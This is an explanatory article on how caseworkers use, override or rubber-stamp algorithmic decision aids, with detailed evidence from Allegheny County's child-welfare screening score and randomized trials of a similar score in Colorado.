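# Caseworker discretion, overrides and rubber-stamping with algorithmic decision aids

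## Caseworkers, discretion and what an override shows

Algorithmic decision aids in public administration are computer tools that help officials make decisions about individual cases, such as whether to investigate a report that a child is in danger, how much help to give someone who has lost a job, or whose welfare claim to check for fraud. Most use past records to produce a risk score, a number or category that ranks a person or family by the predicted chance of some outcome. Some newer ones use a language model to summarise a file or draft the decision. Agencies usually leave the final decision to a caseworker and rely on them to catch the tool's mistakes.

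A caseworker can follow the tool or override it, which means deciding against what it recommends or sets as the default. Either choice can be right or wrong, but agency records usually show only which one the caseworker made.

### Why caseworkers have discretion

The standard account of this kind of work comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. His *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) describes street-level bureaucrats as public employees who constantly deal with citizens in person, work with considerable independence, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. The original examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, but the description fits welfare caseworkers just as well.

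Caseworkers have discretion, meaning room in law or in practice to choose between outcomes. More rules do not necessarily reduce it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky pointed out that welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that staff could hold to the basic eligibility rules but had to choose among the rest. Discretion also survives because some situations are too complicated to write instructions for, and in others the public wants officials to consider a person's individual circumstances. Lipsky gave a less flattering reason as well, that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe their well-being depends on the worker. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds the reason that matters most once a computer is involved: the data may contain errors, or the case may have facts that make a general rule unreliable.

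Caseworkers use this discretion in a hurry. Lipsky cites an observer of one criminal court who found that it handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Hiring more staff helps less than expected, because demand for a public service tends to grow until it has used up the new supply. So workers invent shortcuts. Lipsky lists "rubber-stamping" as one of these, meaning accepting other people's judgements to avoid making an independent assessment. He also mentions judges who informally leave sentencing to probation officers. Rubber-stamping predates algorithmic decision aids. When caseworkers use these aids, it means approving the output without an examination that could have changed it.

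A caseworker's decision can depend on other people's work. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, ran a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers and followed it up with interviews in job centres. They found that many people contribute to a jobseeker's file, which includes notes from colleagues' earlier meetings, papers from a union and reports from medical specialists, all spread over many IT systems. The system still registers the decision as one person's. An override logged under a single name may have come out of an informal conversation with colleagues, and an accepted recommendation may rest on facts that a colleague happened to write down.

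### How computers moved it

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to discretion when large Dutch agencies computerised. Its best example is student grants. Officials once decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

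The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, which left officials with less discretion. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing every application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law made the change official. Form processors replaced the grant officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

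Bovens and Zouridis call an agency of that sort a screen-level bureaucracy. They call an agency a system-level bureaucracy when it handles routine cases without human involvement. The people who build its system still exercise discretion, because someone has to decide what a vague term in the statute means before a computer can apply it. The designers of the student finance system coded the rules on travel expenses according to an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. A misreading in the code affects every applicant it covers, rather than only one caseworker's clients.

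Its authors limit the theory to "decision factories", which apply if/then laws to thousands of similar cases. Laws that list interests for an official to weigh are hard to turn into code. Child protection and help for the unemployed tend to involve this kind of weighing, which may be why agencies in those fields have mostly acquired tools that advise rather than decide. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a later review, makes no claims about social work and reports research which found that front-line discretion still existed but was hidden.

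Two of their observations bear on overrides. Screen-level officials could still get the result they wanted by adjusting what they typed in, and this doesn't show up as an override because the official and the computer agree. The system also determines which cases people see. In 2014 the computer settled 77 percent of Dutch child-benefit applications by itself, and civil servants got the rest, either because of a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international side and the data were incomplete. An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases in which the tool made a recommendation, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were counted.

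### How much the machine settles

Tools differ in how much they leave to the caseworker's discretion. A score alone leaves the most, because a caseworker who sees 14 out of 20 still has to decide what action to take.

A recommendation turns the number into an action, such as "investigate" or "release". Somebody has to choose the cut-off, which means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, therefore distinguishes recommendations from predictions, and tested the effect of recommendations alone. In a natural experiment, bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge bears for a mistake. If that is right, officials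 may follow advice for reasons that have little to do with believing it.

A default goes further, because it takes effect unless someone acts to change it. The child-welfare screening score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, works roughly like a default at the top of its range, where the call screener needs a supervisor's approval to screen out a report (close it without an investigation). Disagreeing with the score therefore takes extra time and a conversation with the supervisor.

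AI-drafted decisions leave officials the least to decide. A language model selects the facts, supplies the reasoning that the official would otherwise have had to do, and writes out the outcome. The official then approves, edits or rejects the text. Drafts also make overrides harder to count. An official who corrects a date but keeps the outcome has not overridden the draft in the usual sense, though the wrong date might have mattered on appeal.

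### Following too much, too little, or unevenly

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite available information that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the tool raised no flag. For example, a screener closes a report because the score is low, although the caller described real danger. In an error of commission, the official acts on a wrong flag, for example by sending an investigator to a family because the score is high, although the file shows why it should be lower. Following a wrong score is not automation bias if nothing in the call or the file pointed to the mistake.

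Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, disregarding a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it was still more accurate than the human alternative. In other experiments, lay people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person. The two sets of experiments studied different situations, and the task may explain part of the difference in results. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research on automation bias concerns cockpits and medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while the work on aversion mostly concerns forecasts, where any predictor will often be wrong. Casework involves both facts, such as whether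 a claimant lives alone, and forecasts, such as whether a child will come to harm in the next year, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

Decision-makers may also show selective adherence, following advice when it matches their own view or a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. The usual example is a bail tool introduced as a reform in Kentucky. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges there ignored the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that racial disparities in release grew. De-Arteaga and colleagues, summarising research on Kentucky, attribute some of the gap to judges in whiter counties following the tool more closely, which can widen a statewide disparity even if no individual judge treats similar defendants differently. The rest arose because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when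 the defendant was Black, and only this part counts as selective adherence.

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats in depth about how they used algorithmic decision aids. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. This is only partly reassuring, because automation bias often involves failing to notice something, and people cannot report in an interview what they did not notice.

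Rubber-stamping, unlike automation bias, describes how the official reached the decision. A rubber-stamped decision may be correct, and usually is when the tool is good, but in a log it looks the same as a careful approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that agencies require officials to give written reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for disagreeing, and audit a sample of the agreements.

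### Why the override rate says little

Suppose a tool used alone would make E errors. Staff then review its output. Some of their overrides are corrective: they replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision. Others are harmful, replacing a right recommendation with a wrong decision. So

errors after review = E − corrective overrides + harmful overrides.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which the tool gets 100 wrong, and give the same cases to three teams.

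| | Overrides | Corrective | Harmful | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Team A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Team B | 200 | 20 | 180 | 260 |

Team B overrides four times as often as Team A, but it leaves more than twice as many errors as a team that never looked at a file. A manager worried about rubber-stamping might still admire Team B for its override rate.

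With only two possible answers, every override is either corrective or harmful. If O is the number of overrides and p is the share that are corrective, the tool's E errors become E + (1 − 2p) × O after review. Review therefore reduces errors only if p is above one half. For Team A it is 0.8, and for Team B it is 0.1. Because the tool is wrong in 10 percent of all cases, overrides chosen at random would also be corrective about 10 percent of the time, so Team B's judgement adds nothing. Reducing errors through review gets harder as tools improve. If the tool made 10 errors in 1,000 cases, only one random override in a hundred would be corrective, but reviewers would still need to be right in more than half of their overrides.

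Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made override decisions no better than random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, which an average across all the judges would have hidden.

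One weakness of the formula is that it counts all errors equally, while officials consider some worse than others. Suppose that missing a child in danger is ten times as bad as a needless visit, that each of Team B's 20 corrective overrides caught such a child, and that its 180 harmful ones sent investigators to families who did not need them. The overrides would then have prevented harm equal to 200 needless visits while causing 180, a small net benefit. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, but any cut-off implies some such ratio, even if nobody wrote it down. Another weakness appears when a decision has more than two possible answers, such as the amount of a benefit. An override can then replace one wrong answer with another, which is neither corrective nor harmful and leaves the number of errors unchanged.

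### What counts as wrong

The table assumes that somebody knows which 100 recommendations were wrong. Usually nobody does.

A social worker visits the family and reports back only if the screener opens an investigation. If the screener closes the report, there is no comparable evidence to check the decision against. Similarly, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases that defendant, and an agency that refuses someone a training place does not learn how the training would have affected them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines whose outcomes they can observe.

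It affects some parts of the count more than others. If half of Team A's 50 overrides opened an investigation despite a low score and the other half closed a report despite a high one, the agency can check the 25 families it visited. For the other 25, it knows only whether someone rang the hotline again. The same is true of low-scoring reports that the screener closed, so the agency cannot work out E either. Even for the families it visits, the label is another official's judgement about whether to open a case.

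This problem has partial solutions. If cases are assigned to officials more or less at random, the outcomes of people a lenient official lets through give some idea of what would have happened to similar people a strict official held back. Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods for this. An agency could also investigate a small random sample of the reports it would otherwise close, though each extra visit would intrude on a family whose report had not seemed to justify one.

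Overrides are harder to judge because the caseworker may be trying to do something the tool does not predict. A child-welfare score estimates particular future events, such as removal from the home. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screener must also weigh what the caller said, whether someone has investigated the family recently, and what resources the agency has. A screener can therefore trust the score completely and still decide against it, and the override is not necessarily an error if the prediction comes true. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and excuse an override because of "other considerations", which can include anything from a statutory duty to favouritism. Lipsky found street-level workers privately narrowing their jobs to something they could manage, such as police officers who kept the peace but neglected law enforcement, and teachers who concentrated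 on a few promising pupils. To judge an override made for reasons outside the prediction, a reviewer has to know the reasons and whether the law allows them.

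## Allegheny County's child-welfare screening score

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-welfare hotline since August 2016. It was the first automated predictive model to help child-protection staff decide which reports to investigate. Counties in Colorado have since adopted similar tools, and a Danish tool is modeled on Allegheny's. A software fault makes the Allegheny tool especially useful for studying overrides, because for about two and a half years screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores for some families.

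### From the call to the decision

State staff first sort each report into one of two legal categories. Allegations of abuse are investigated whatever the score. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, roughly four in five reports, which concern neglect, truancy, a parent's drug use and similar risks.

The screener records the caller's account, checks the names against a county database and adds anyone else in the household. The screener can also look up earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history, public benefits and behavioural-health care there. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20 only after entering the details of the report. The whole process takes 25 to 35 minutes per call, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

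The screener then recommends closing the report, investigating it, or sending someone out to see whether an investigation is needed. A supervisor reviews the recommendation, and the highest-scoring reports can be closed only with the supervisor's approval.

An investigator from a regional office visits the family and decides, with another supervisor, whether to open a case for services. In serious cases, a court may order the child's removal from the home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in 2024 that investigators never see the score, so a high score cannot directly influence their findings. The hotline does not receive those findings. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had referred for investigation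 or turned away, which gave them little chance to improve.

### How the tool has changed

The original version ran two models for every child. One estimated the chance that the child would live away from home, and the other estimated the chance of another report about the child. The screener saw the highest result across both models and all the children. A household whose highest results were 15 on one model and 17 on the other got a 17. Each additional child therefore gave a household another chance of a high score.

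Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, list the later changes to the defaults.

| In force from | What the score predicts | Default is to investigate | Default is to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Removal from home, or another report | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| November 2018 | Removal from home | Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | Score of 10 or less, all children 12 or older |
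| October 2019 | Removal from home | Same | Score of 12 or less, all children 7 or older |

The county dropped the prediction of further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Since November 2018, screeners have seen the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number when a case meets a default. The developers re-estimated the model with new data in July 2019.

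Sources disagree about how hard it is to override the low-risk default. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say an override requires a supervisor, while Rittenhouse and colleagues report that opening an investigation despite the default requires no special approval.

The tool still appears to be in use in 2026. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes it in the present tense, as supporting screeners' judgement rather than replacing it.

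### How often staff override it

The first version labelled its highest-scoring referrals "mandatory" screen-ins. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66 percent of these referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 and closed the rest. In another count, covering December 2016 to November 2018, agreement with the default was 61 percent. Cheng and Chouldechova's figure for December 2016 to July 2018 was 63 percent.

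Agreement is lower in counts that extend to later dates. Staff may have become more willing to override the tool as they got used to it, but the counts do not cover the same referrals. The 66 percent figure includes the tool's first four months, when it could not score a referral if the database had no records on the children. Until September 2017 the county also usually closed new reports about families with an open case, and after that it usually investigated them, so a change in the rate could reflect policy rather than staff's opinion of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues and Cheng and Chouldechova both left out families already under investigation.

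In the most recent figures, which start in October 2019, staff investigated 82 percent of children labeled high-risk and 19 percent of those labeled low-risk. This suggests an override rate of just under a fifth for each label. But these figures have the same problem, because about 15 percent of all the children in the data belonged to families with an open case, where staff had much less choice. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's adjusted estimate for the high-risk group, which accounts for open cases and other factors, is 77 percent. Overrides of the high-risk default have probably become less common since the first version, though not rare.

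### What happened when the scores were wrong

The fault lay in the database queries that supplied the model with a family's history. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could omit past events. Other mismatches had ordinary causes, such as a change in the alleged perpetrator after the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term "assessed score" for the score recalculated later with the correct inputs. They compared it with the score screeners had seen, and most pairs were equal or close.

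The study covered 11,802 referrals, after excluding those without a score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those involving families already under investigation. If screeners had simply followed the score shown on the screen, they would have treated families with the same score alike, whether or not it was correct.

Screeners did not do so when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those who should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Families wrongly missing the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated as families who had it, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

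The outcomes of the investigations support these decisions. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 range, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

Screeners compensated much less for scores that were too high. Except at the top of the range, they investigated families with these scores about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. At the top, they overrode the mandatory label and did not investigate 43 percent of the families who carried it by mistake, compared with 34 percent of all families who carried it.

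That nine-point difference is the study's closest measure of corrective overrides. The first version set a default only through the mandatory label, so investigating a family with a score of 12 was not strictly an override. The impressive result about low scores therefore mostly doesn't measure overrides, and the evidence on overrides is weak.

The 57 percent figure also depends on very few cases. In 2022 De-Arteaga and colleagues reanalysed the data with a regression that accounted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. They counted only 41 referrals that wrongly carried the label. With so few, the figure could easily be off by 15 points in either direction. The reanalysis found hints of automation bias in these referrals, but there were too few to settle the question. The mistaken label seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations led to services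 less often than comparable ones.

The reanalysis also showed that other facts about a case partly predicted the errors. A faulty query could omit history only for families that had some, so the underestimated families probably had longer records than others with the same displayed score. Screeners could open those records. A screener who relied only on the call and the file would have appeared to correct the score without noticing that it was wrong.

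Screeners did, however, use the score alongside the other information they already relied on. After the tool arrived, they still investigated around 45 percent of all referrals, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent for families whose assessed score merited the mandatory label.

The assessed score is "correct" in this study only in the sense that it is what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so it can still be wrong about a child.

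### Why screeners could make up for the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons. Screeners still had information from the call and the original records, which often contained the facts missing from the calculation. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without a score.

Cheng and Chouldechova's study can be used to test the second reason. They divided 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had worked at the hotline before and after the tool arrived; 16 juniors, who had started afterwards; and 49 temporary staff. Across 28,736 referrals, juniors followed the score slightly more closely than seniors did. With other recorded facts about the referral held constant, one extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for a junior and 0.8 for a senior. Seniors also investigated more families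 than juniors at almost every score.

When the score was too low, though, all three groups adjusted by about the same amount. On referrals without the mandatory label, an underestimated score raised the chance of an investigation by 14 or 15 percentage points for senior, junior and temporary screeners alike. No group clearly adjusted for scores that were too high. Screeners evidently did not need to have learned the job without the tool to catch underestimates. But the juniors worked alongside experienced colleagues and supervisors, so an office where nobody had ever worked without a score might do worse.

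Access to the call and the records is therefore the better explanation, and it also fits the lopsided pattern. A caller's description of a hungry child or a parent's long record gives a screener a reason to investigate despite a low score, but it is harder to learn from a half-hour call that a family is safer than its score suggests. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may instead prefer investigating a family needlessly to missing a child in danger, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

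The fault lasted until February 2019. Screeners compensated for its effects one family at a time without realising that anything was broken. The tool showed them a score but not its inputs. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault by showing a zero beside a parent with a long record. But De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

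### What screeners said about the score

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's call screeners. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summary of their work, screeners used the details of an allegation to form an explanation of the family's problems, and relied on it when deciding whether to follow the score. Such an explanation can include information the model isn't given, such as why a parent missed an appointment.

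Screeners had attended training on the tool but did not know which data it used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly altered information to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Their conclusions were not always accurate. For example, a screener who wrongly believes that the score already includes the caller's allegation could discount the allegation.

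Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They thought the agency discounted their feedback. So recorded agreement with the default can include cases in which the screener disagreed but did not think it was worth arguing with the supervisor.

An earlier study found that screeners' decisions matched their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they matched the score. The county sees this partly as a sign that staff did not understand why the tool flagged certain families, and plans better training and individual feedback on overrides.

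### Whether the overrides were right

None of the studies gives a full count of corrective and harmful overrides, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's tables allow a rough check from October 2019 onward. The tables count each child in each cluster of reports separately. They also include families with open cases, so some of the decisions below were not discretionary.

Staff closed 928 cases labelled high-risk without investigating them. Within 180 days, 2.8 percent of the children in those cases had been removed from home, compared with 9.3 percent of the high-risk children whom staff did investigate. Investigation is the usual route to removal, so this comparison is biased towards making staff look good at picking out the safer families. New reports are a fairer measure, since anyone can make one. About 36 percent of the closed cases led to another report within 180 days, compared with 40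 percent of the investigated ones. That difference is small, although an investigation may itself change how often people report a family.

Staff also overrode the low-risk label and investigated 339 cases. Of these, 54 (about 16 percent) led to services or a link with an existing case. If those outcomes are the test of a right decision, roughly five in six overrides sent an investigator to a family that did not need one. The overrides would still be worthwhile if missing a child who needs help is more than about five times as bad as a needless investigation, and many people would accept that ratio. The count of 54 may be too high as a measure of success because it includes links to cases that were already open.

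Stanford researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated the screening score twice for the county. Their first evaluation, in 2019, covered the original model and reported that more of the children under investigation turned out to need further help. The second compared families before August 2016 with those after October 2019. The adjusted chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points overall, but by 21 points for the high-risk group. Among families whose reports staff had closed, the chance of another report within 180 days fell by 1.4 points, to 25 percent.

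The second evaluation concluded that the tool and the policies around it had modestly improved screening, but it could not separate the tool's effect from that of the policies. The comparison spans more than three years, several policy changes and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. To get some idea of how much these mattered, the evaluators looked at allegations of abuse, which the score does not affect. Removals within 180 days fell by about a third after screened-in neglect reports, but they also fell by a third after abuse reports, so the tool may have had little to do with the decline.

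Studies disagree about whether investigations now lead to services more often. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the share leading to services fell by 8 percentage points, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it rose by almost 9. The studies used different periods and methods, and the county calls the evidence inconclusive.

### What overrides did to racial gaps

Black children make up a far larger share of the county's reports than of its population, and staff investigate a larger share of reports about them than of reports about other children. Whether the tool helps depends on what it is compared with.

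*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those that would have resulted from following the score alone. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the study found that the tool's own decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

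De-Arteaga and colleagues made a similar comparison in their reanalysis. They ranked the referrals by displayed score and supposed that the county investigated the highest-scoring ones, keeping the total number of investigations the same. The county would then have investigated 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points. Screeners using the tool actually investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points. Before the tool, the figures were 68 and 59 percent, also a gap of 9 points.

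So workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but the gap was no smaller than before. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the score differently for Black children. The difference came from the other information screeners used. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the score to decide alone. That is a fair criticism of its relevance to the county's record, but the comparison is still the right one for asking what human discretion adds.

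Rittenhouse and two colleagues who had helped build the tool, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, asked instead whether people did better with the tool than without it. They compared how investigation rates changed for Black and white children, using records from 2010 to 2020. The tool reduced the gap between the two groups by 2.0 percentage points, from 10.9. Among children with the same score and similar allegations, the gap fell from 5.9 points by 2.7, or 46 percent. In the highest-scoring group, it fell from 10.6 points by 8.8, or 83 percent.

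The default makes closing a report hardest in the top group, which suggests that the gap narrowed there because staff had less room to depart from the score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's adjusted figures show that before the tool, staff investigated 52 percent of white children and 59 percent of Black children who would have had the high-risk label. Afterwards they investigated about 78 percent of both. The gap closed because investigation rates rose for both groups, and rose more for white children. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the additional families needed investigating.

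Both findings can be true because discretion offset a disparity in the scores, while the default offset a disparity in how people treated families with similar scores.

The measured change in the screening gap between Black and white children also depends on whether the gap is adjusted for risk. The county reports that the second Stanford evaluation found a 32 percent reduction, but this refers to the adjusted gap, which fell from 5.0 points to 3.4, a change small enough to be chance. The unadjusted gap grew from about 7 points to 13, as the share investigated rose from 49 to 57 percent for Black children and from 42 to 43 percent for white children. Adjustment compares children in the same risk category, so it excludes any part of the gap that comes from Black children having higher scores. The unadjusted figures also include families with open cases, whom Rittenhouse and colleagues left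 out, and the new policy of investigating those families may account for some of the increase.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault had made displayed scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. Once they accounted for this, or for the details of the allegations, race was no longer significantly associated with the decision. There could still be bias in who gets reported or in what the records contain. A smaller gap also doesn't show that decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group.

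### The critics and the county

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), warned that tools like this one can automate old patterns of discrimination. One concern is that many of the records come from public services, so the model has more data on a family that has sought public help than on one that paid for help privately. A screener who notices that this has raised a family's score can correct it with an override, but the next family with the same history will get the same high score.

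The American Civil Liberties Union has argued that choices in the tool's design, such as showing the highest score of any child in the household, are really policy decisions. In a 2021 survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, the organisation found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare.

The county replies that the tool should be compared with screening before its introduction. Without the tool, it reports, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. This is a reasonable argument that the tool makes screening more consistent, but a weaker one that it makes screening more accurate, because the risk levels come from the model's own scores. The county also cites the studies of racial gaps and an ethical review that supported the tool.

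Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, whose reactions were mostly negative. The county considers many of their concerns unjustified and points out that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence would not resolve all of the concerns, because some participants wanted the county to give the money to families instead and others objected to the surveillance.

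A more basic disagreement is about what the score measures. Allegheny County's public page describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The county's 2024 summary defines it more exactly as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. Removal depends on decisions by investigators and judges as well as on what happens to the child, so a model could predict removals accurately and still repeat any bias in those decisions.

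## Child-welfare risk scores tested in Colorado and other US counties

The evaluations of Allegheny County's tool compared screening before and after the county started using it. In two Colorado counties, researchers instead ran trials that randomly assigned whether staff could see a score.

The Colorado tools also left staff more freedom. They displayed a score but set no default and recommended no action, so strictly speaking staff had nothing to override and there is no override rate. The trials instead compare decisions made with and without a score, and one also tracks what happened to the children.

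### A trial with hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a trial in a large, unnamed Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The tool had the same lead developers as Allegheny's and also scores the risk of removal within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The model does not use the new allegation, so a child with no history could get a very low score even if the caller had described sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate.

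Teams, usually of four to six staff, screen the reports together on weekday mornings. During the trial, someone read the caller's account aloud, then one member, typically the supervisor, looked up the score. The team talked until everyone agreed on what to do. Nobody had to consult the tool, but the teams mentioned the score in their notes for at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

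The trial assigned whole households at random, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. For families in the control group, the screen showed no score and the discussion went ahead as usual.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Hospitals treat children whether or not anyone has investigated their families, so these records largely avoid the selective labels problem. Their main measure was an index averaging six counts, including injuries, urgent admissions, avoidable emergency visits and visits related to drugs or alcohol.

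Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4.6 percent of the time (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not.

Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, or about 0.03 per child from a base of 0.17, just missing significance at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.068). The paper's abstract, dated January 2025, gives a fall of 29 percent, but the table covering all 4,681 children gives 21. The other five counts also fell, but not significantly. The most striking result, a 60 percent drop in the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index, is highly significant, but this measure was not in the plan the researchers registered before the trial.

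The plan named the six counts but not how to combine them. Other combinations gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children who should have had a score, and these children did no better than the control group, as expected if the tool itself reduced harm. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. The trial is good evidence that the tool reduced harm, though a small amount of contrary evidence could overturn that conclusion.

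### Where the improvement came from

Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, and in both groups a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a score of 1. Teams with the tool did not investigate more high-scoring children, so that does not explain the result.

There are sensible reasons for this, even though it looks as if the team ignored the score. By law, the decision depends largely on the current allegation, which the score leaves out. The agency also already knew many of the high-scoring families. In the previous year, investigators had visited 30 percent of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have added little.

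The teams seem to have changed which children they chose among those with similar scores. Chance had formed the two groups, so they should have faced the same danger on average. Yet among children whose reports the teams closed, the harm index was later 0.06 standard deviations lower for those with an available score. The teams had apparently become better at recognising which children they could safely leave alone. This difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and some closed reports still led to voluntary services, so the test is imperfect.

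Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6 percent in the control group. Investigators did not normally see the score themselves, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder for injuries.

Grimon and Mills propose that the score left teams more time and attention for what was new in the call, because it summarised a family's history in one number. They looked for signs of this in the discussion notes, which were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody when teams had the tool, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital.

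The explanation is plausible, but word counts are a crude measure of attention. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to consider the family's history. If so, a good checklist might have had the same effect.

### What the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have broken state law. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in such a group from the control group, where teams had decided without a score. They ranked those children by score and assumed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent, which kept the number of investigations the same. They then worked out each child's harm based on both the team's decision and the one the algorithm would have made.

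| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the harm recorded | Assume that skipping the visit would have done no damage |
| Team closed | Subtract an assumed benefit from a visit | Use the harm recorded |

The assumption in the top right cell favors the algorithm, since it treats every visit the algorithm would have skipped as useless. Nobody knows the benefit in the bottom left cell, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. Under the values they consider realistic, teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have in this best case, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results therefore give no reason to hand the decision to the algorithm, though they don't prove that people improved on it either.

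A related comparison suggests how much a default like Allegheny County's, to investigate the highest-scoring reports, would have helped here. In the control group, children who would have scored 20 but whose reports the team closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the 20 and closed the report anyway, the index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. A mandatory investigation might have caught many children in danger before the tool arrived, but would have caught few that the teams missed once they had the score. This is encouraging evidence that staff can depart from a high score for good reasons, although it comes from a small part of the sample and again falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.070).

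### Which findings on equity hold up

When caseworkers did not have the score, Black, Hispanic, low-income and female children had higher harm indices than other children. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the tool cut these gaps by 50 to 80 percent, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data.

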